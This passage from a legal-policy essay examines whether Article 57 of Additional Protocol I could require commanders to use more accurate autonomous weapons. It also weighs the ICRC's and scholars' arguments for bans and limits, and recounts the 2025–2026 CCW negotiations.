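| Machine, equal errors | 5% | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The machine does less harm than the human-directed attack only if its error rate is below about 11.3%. Above that rate, Article 57 would forbid using the machine if the human-directed attack was feasible and equally effective.

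The commander also has to know whether the machine's error rate is below the 11.3% threshold. Twenty-five realistic trials without a mistake would be fairly good evidence that it is, because a machine with an error rate of 11.3% would pass them all only about 5% of the time. But a machine with an error rate of 5% would also fail that test nearly three times in four. With 100 trials, the machine could make up to five mistakes and an error rate of 11.3% or more would still be unlikely.

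These trials provide little evidence about the error rate in a town where people dress, drive and carry things differently from those in the test. The legal review that states must carry out before using a new weapon does not supply that evidence. Schmitt explains that the review generally considers the weapon's intended use and leaves the precautions for a particular attack to be judged later. An enemy can also change the error rate by disguising targets. Schmitt points out that enemies have deceived human soldiers for centuries. But a disguise that fools one machine will probably fool every other machine running the same program.

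Without good evidence of the machine's error rate, a commander has no duty to use it. Wood notes that, under the law, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so later proof that the machine would have done better would not make the human-directed attack unlawful.

Suppose the evidence is good and the machine errs only 5% of the time. Each attack then kills 0.44 civilians on average instead of 0.675. But if the force makes 200 attacks with machines where it would have made 100 with people, expected civilian deaths rise from 67.5 to 87.5. Expected deaths increase whenever the number of attacks grows by more than about 54%.

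Growth on that scale is plausible because autonomous weapons put no crew at risk and, like guided bombs, would make more attacks proportionate. Article 57's rule on choosing weapons applies to each attack separately, so all 200 attacks could comply with it even if more civilians died in total than before. The extra attacks might still save lives overall if they shortened the war or replaced shelling, but the rule does not require anyone to check whether they would.

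Margulies defends a broad reading of "constant care" that would at least require a state to look for such a pattern and try to correct it. But he describes good faith as a relaxed standard, and it would not set a limit on total deaths.

### Whether machines should be non-lethal

Part of the case for autonomous weapons is that they have no lives to lose. Trabucco and Heller report the roboticist Ron Arkin's view that a machine can therefore hold its fire and gather more information, even if the enemy destroys it as a result. Jensen quotes a similar point from the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who says the law cannot strictly demand that soldiers die to save civilians, but an army can expose machines to destruction.

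This reasoning can extend to the weapons a machine carries. Soldiers often kill because an enemy would otherwise kill them. That justification does not apply to a machine, so perhaps it should carry only weapons that disable people.

Article 57 supports part of this argument. Risk to an attacker's own forces can make a precaution infeasible, and removing the crew removes that risk. A commander would then find it harder to justify attacking without first having the machine wait, move closer or look again. Preserving an expensive machine for later missions could still count as a reason to skip a precaution, but it is a weaker reason than keeping a soldier alive.

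The article can also favour a non-lethal weapon where civilians are nearby. If a disabling weapon cut the deaths from each mistake from four to 0.4, expected deaths from the machine that selects the wrong target 15% of the time would fall from 0.81 to 0.27, below the 0.675 for the human-directed attack. The commander would have to use the disabling weapon if it would stop the enemy just as well and did not cause so many injuries that it lost its advantage.

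But this duty protects civilians. Article 57's rule on choosing weapons does not include enemy soldiers' deaths in the harm to be minimised, so it gives no reason to spare them when no civilians are at risk. Other rules protect soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and Schmitt notes that the law also bans weapons that cause suffering with no military purpose. Neither protection forbids killing an enemy who is still fighting, even when the attacker is a machine with no life at risk. The machine may also be defending people. If an enemy is about to fire on a patrol, a weapon that takes a minute to disable him would not achieve the same result as one that kills him at once.

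## Whether such weapons could be forbidden even if they were more accurate

The argument for a duty assumes that using the autonomous weapon would otherwise be lawful, and a treaty could make it unlawful. Article 57 requires commanders to choose the least harmful of the weapons they may lawfully use, so once a state has joined a ban, its forces have no duty to use the banned weapon, however few civilians it would kill. A commander can obey both Article 57 and the ban by using another weapon or calling off the attack.

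In Wood's example of the command centre, a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. The commander could lawfully use the bomb instead of the autonomous drone, and between two and five more civilians would die. But the ban would cause no additional deaths if a pilot could fly the same drone and do at least as well.

### Weapons already banned despite their precision

The law of war already bans some weapons however precisely they strike. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid poison, whether it is in a well or on a dart meant for one soldier. In 1995, states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though a laser aimed at one soldier's eyes endangers bystanders less than most bullets do. It does not ban lasers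 that guide bombs.

The reasons for these bans do not easily apply to accurate autonomous weapons. States objected to what a blinding laser does to its victim, but a bullet from an autonomous drone makes the same wound as a bullet from a soldier. Most states have also banned anti-personnel mines, which seem a closer precedent because they are simple autonomous weapons. However, the ICRC explains that ban as a response to the mines' indiscriminate effects, so it offers little support for banning a machine that discriminates well.

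Tear gas is a better comparison. Police may use it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids it as a method of warfare. Soldiers clearing a building where fighters are hiding among civilians may therefore throw grenades, if the attack is proportionate, but may not use tear gas, which might kill nobody. Defenders of the rule usually argue that a ban on all gas is easier to keep than a ban on some, since an enemy under attack cannot tell which gas is being used. At least one government, the United States, has thought the harm to civilians from a complete ban worth avoiding. An executive order of 1975 still allows its forces to use tear gas where the enemy uses civilians as a screen and the gas would reduce civilian casualties.

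A ban on accurate autonomous weapons could be justified in a similar way if allowing them would do more harm overall than their best uses would prevent. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns, for example, that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Article 57 does not cover such effects, because it concerns the choice among weapons available for a single attack.

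### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, grant that autonomous weapons may be more precise than human-controlled ones and better at following the law. They object to the weapons anyway, on three premises:

1. The law of war permits force against lawful targets but does not oblige anyone to use it.
2. People can decline to use that permission, and this freedom is fundamental to human dignity and to humanity in war.
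3. Autonomous weapons systematically apply force to the full extent the law allows.

They conclude that using such weapons without meaningful human control may violate the humanitarian ethos of IHL even when it breaks no specific rule.

The first premise is correct, and soldiers do sometimes hold back. George Orwell could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War, but he wrote that he chose not to because the man was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers.

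The third premise is weaker. A machine applies force as far as its instructions allow, and an army can make those instructions stricter than the law. It could program a drone to destroy tanks but never fire at the crews who climb out. Such a rule might spare more people than occasional acts of mercy do. But someone has to think of the category in advance, and no army would have written a rule about trousers, so programmed restraint cannot replace a decision to spare one person in circumstances nobody foresaw.

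Soldiers also use their freedom to do worse than the law allows. A soldier who can spare a lawful target can also shoot a prisoner in revenge, which a machine would not do unless someone had programmed or ordered it to. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that the law already forbids shooting the prisoner and permits sparing the target. They would be right, but we still would not know whether soldiers spare more people than they unlawfully harm.

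The answer also depends on whose lives count. In the invented figures used earlier, 100 attacks by the better machine killed about 24 fewer civilians than 100 human-directed attacks. Suppose each attack is on ten enemy soldiers, and human troops let 3% of them go. The machines would then kill 30 more soldiers. Only civilian deaths count under Article 57, so it favours the machines. Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on dignity, so comparing death tolls cannot refute it, but anyone who accepts their conclusion has to accept that more civilians could die as a result.

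The argument about mercy is strongest against machines that search for and attack individual people. It is weaker for long-range shelling, because a gunner firing at a barracks several kilometres away cannot see anyone to spare, and for a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun does not replace any decision about mercy.

### Dignity and the idealised soldier

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was more concerned with the dignity of the person killed. He objected to "death by algorithm" because software treats a person as a set of data that matches a target profile, and because the victim has no human to appeal to.

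One reply is that a landmine or a long-range shell offers no chance of appeal either. Another is that the potential victims might prefer the machine. Each civilian in Wood's command centre would presumably choose the drone over the bomb if asked beforehand. Heyns could answer that the drone's victims would die because software had misread an object in their hands, which is the kind of death he objected to. But avoiding such deaths hardly seems worth killing everyone in the building. His argument is stronger when the machine's advantage is small, or when it selects soldiers whom a human might have spared.

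Kevin Jon Heller, who co-wrote *Beyond the Ban*, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does not give way to fear or anger. Real soldiers often kill without any of the deliberation that the dignity argument assumes. This is a serious problem for Heyns if the moral difference depends on someone weighing the victim's life. It is less of a problem for Shany and Shereshevsky, whose argument requires only that people are free to hold back and sometimes do. Heller's criticism lowers the standard that machines have to meet, but does not show that they meet it.

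### Who would be responsible

Critics also argue that nobody would be responsible for a machine's unlawful killings. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bus that the weapon's designers and the commander reasonably expected it to ignore. None of them intended the attack, and a court cannot punish the machine.

Shany and Shereshevsky leave this problem aside but list several proposed solutions. Magdalena Pacholska argues that the ordinary law of state responsibility applies. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose a form of liability for commanders, and Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts", under which states would have to pay for the harm.

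Human errors can also leave no one criminally responsible. The American soldiers in Afghanistan who mistook sickles for guns did not commit a war crime if their mistake was honest. If the lack of a culprit justified banning autonomous weapons, it would also count against giving rifles to frightened soldiers. A stronger objection is that a commander could launch an autonomous weapon recklessly and then blame its software. A rule that held commanders responsible for using weapons they did not understand would address much of this problem. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), goes some way towards such a rule. It rejects any transfer of responsibility to machines and requires states to ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command.

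### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people, and those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The latter could include weapons that keep learning after activation. The treaty would allow all other autonomous weapons, but would limit their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use. It would also confine them to situations without civilians or civilian objects, and require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

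The ICRC bases its position partly on its reading of existing law. It argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions all presuppose human judgement about the particular context, because people have to determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot know its exact target in advance, so they have to assess every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

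The ICRC is most doubtful about attacks on people, because their legal status can change in seconds. A soldier who was a lawful target when the commander activated the weapon may be wounded or surrendering by the time it detects him. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations.

Jensen, by contrast, reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what must do it. The wording partly supports the ICRC, since the article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. But a commander who activates a machine has also planned and decided upon an attack. The text makes that commander answerable for the result but does not clearly require a person to look at each target immediately before the strike. The ICRC therefore has a good case that people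 must remain responsible, but a weaker one that existing law prohibits a reliable machine from selecting targets. Its call for new rules suggests that it does not want to rely on existing law alone.

The ICRC's proposed limits would also remove almost any duty to use autonomous weapons. That duty could arise only near civilians or their property, and the ICRC would not allow the weapons there.

### What a ban would cost

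The main argument against a ban is that more civilians would die under it if the machines proved better than the alternatives. Schmitt made this argument in 2013, and Russia made a similar one in September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference. Russia's delegate said that such weapons had big humanitarian advantages and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Supporters of a ban reply that the benefit is hypothetical, and the lack of field evidence supports this.

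That reply does not settle the question, because the danger a ban would prevent is partly hypothetical too. If commanders always knew how often a machine made mistakes, Article 57 would already forbid them to use one that was worse for civilians than a feasible and equally effective alternative. A ban saves civilians in attacks where commanders would wrongly trust the machine.

The earlier invented figures roughly illustrate the trade-off. Suppose commanders believe that a machine picks the wrong target 5% of the time, but the true rate may be 15%. For every 100 attacks, using the machine instead of human direction saves about 24 civilians if the commanders are right and kills about 14 more if they are wrong. On these figures, a ban would save civilian lives on average if the chance that the commanders are right is below about 37%.

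Further testing could change those odds, so a ban on use alone, with a date for reviewing the evidence, would give up fewer of the possible benefits than a ban that also covered testing. The ICRC wants to restrict the weapons without waiting for the evidence, because patterns of development and use may become hard to reverse. It cites the ban on blinding lasers as a success because states agreed to it before armies had used the lasers widely. It is partly too late to do the same for autonomous weapons, which armies already use against missiles, radars and warships.

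A ban may also be hard to maintain if the weapons are useful. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they fear a Russian attack.

### Limits on targets, places and duration

A treaty could restrict autonomous weapons without forbidding them near civilians. Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

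The ICRC wants a stricter rule that limits targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These are less likely than other targets to become civilian between the weapon's activation and its strike. A civilian bus, by contrast, might carry troops in the morning and be back on its normal route by the afternoon.

Time limits reduce the same risk. Suppose civilian vehicles that the weapon could mistake for targets enter the area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/2), which is about 8% for a weapon active for ten minutes and about 95% for one active for six hours.

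A duty to use autonomous weapons could still exist under rules like these. An enemy missile launcher parked in a town might move too often for a guided bomb with a fixed aimpoint. A small autonomous munition could search a few streets for ten minutes and destroy the launcher, while the only effective alternative might be to bomb the whole block. If the treaty allowed the munition, Article 57 would still apply to the choice and could require the commander to use it. The restrictions would strengthen the case for a duty, because a commander can predict a weapon's error rate more confidently for one type of target in a small area than for a whole city.

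### Where states stand after Geneva

In September 2026, the CCW's expert group finished three years of work with a report that all its members accepted. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed the report for affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and for restricting systems that cannot comply. But the report dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Omitting predictability and reliability matters for Article 57 as well as for a ban, because a commander cannot compare expected harm without some idea of how the machine will behave.

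States also disagree about what the remaining wording means. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL, according to a United Nations transcript. Under the chair's explanation of the definition, a system counts as autonomous if it can choose its own targets within a category such as tanks, but apparently not if it attacks a particular formation that the commander has already identified. A ban using that definition would not cover the second kind of weapon, so Article 57 could still require its use.

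Under the December 2025 draft, forces may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that they do. The draft does not address humanitarian benefits or when a more accurate autonomous weapon would be obligatory, so it does not affect the argument from Article 57.

Support for negotiating a treaty has grown. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries when it called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's members (70). Midway through the review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument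 on autonomous weapons*.

The CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference weakened a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the final morning, the text had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding or what it would contain.

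This outcome does not ban any autonomous weapon, and any member can block a binding text later. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. States banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. A separate ban on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that joined it, while the others would remain subject to the existing rule on precautions. If autonomous weapons proved better at sparing civilians, one of two allies planning the same attack could be forbidden to use them while the other was required to.
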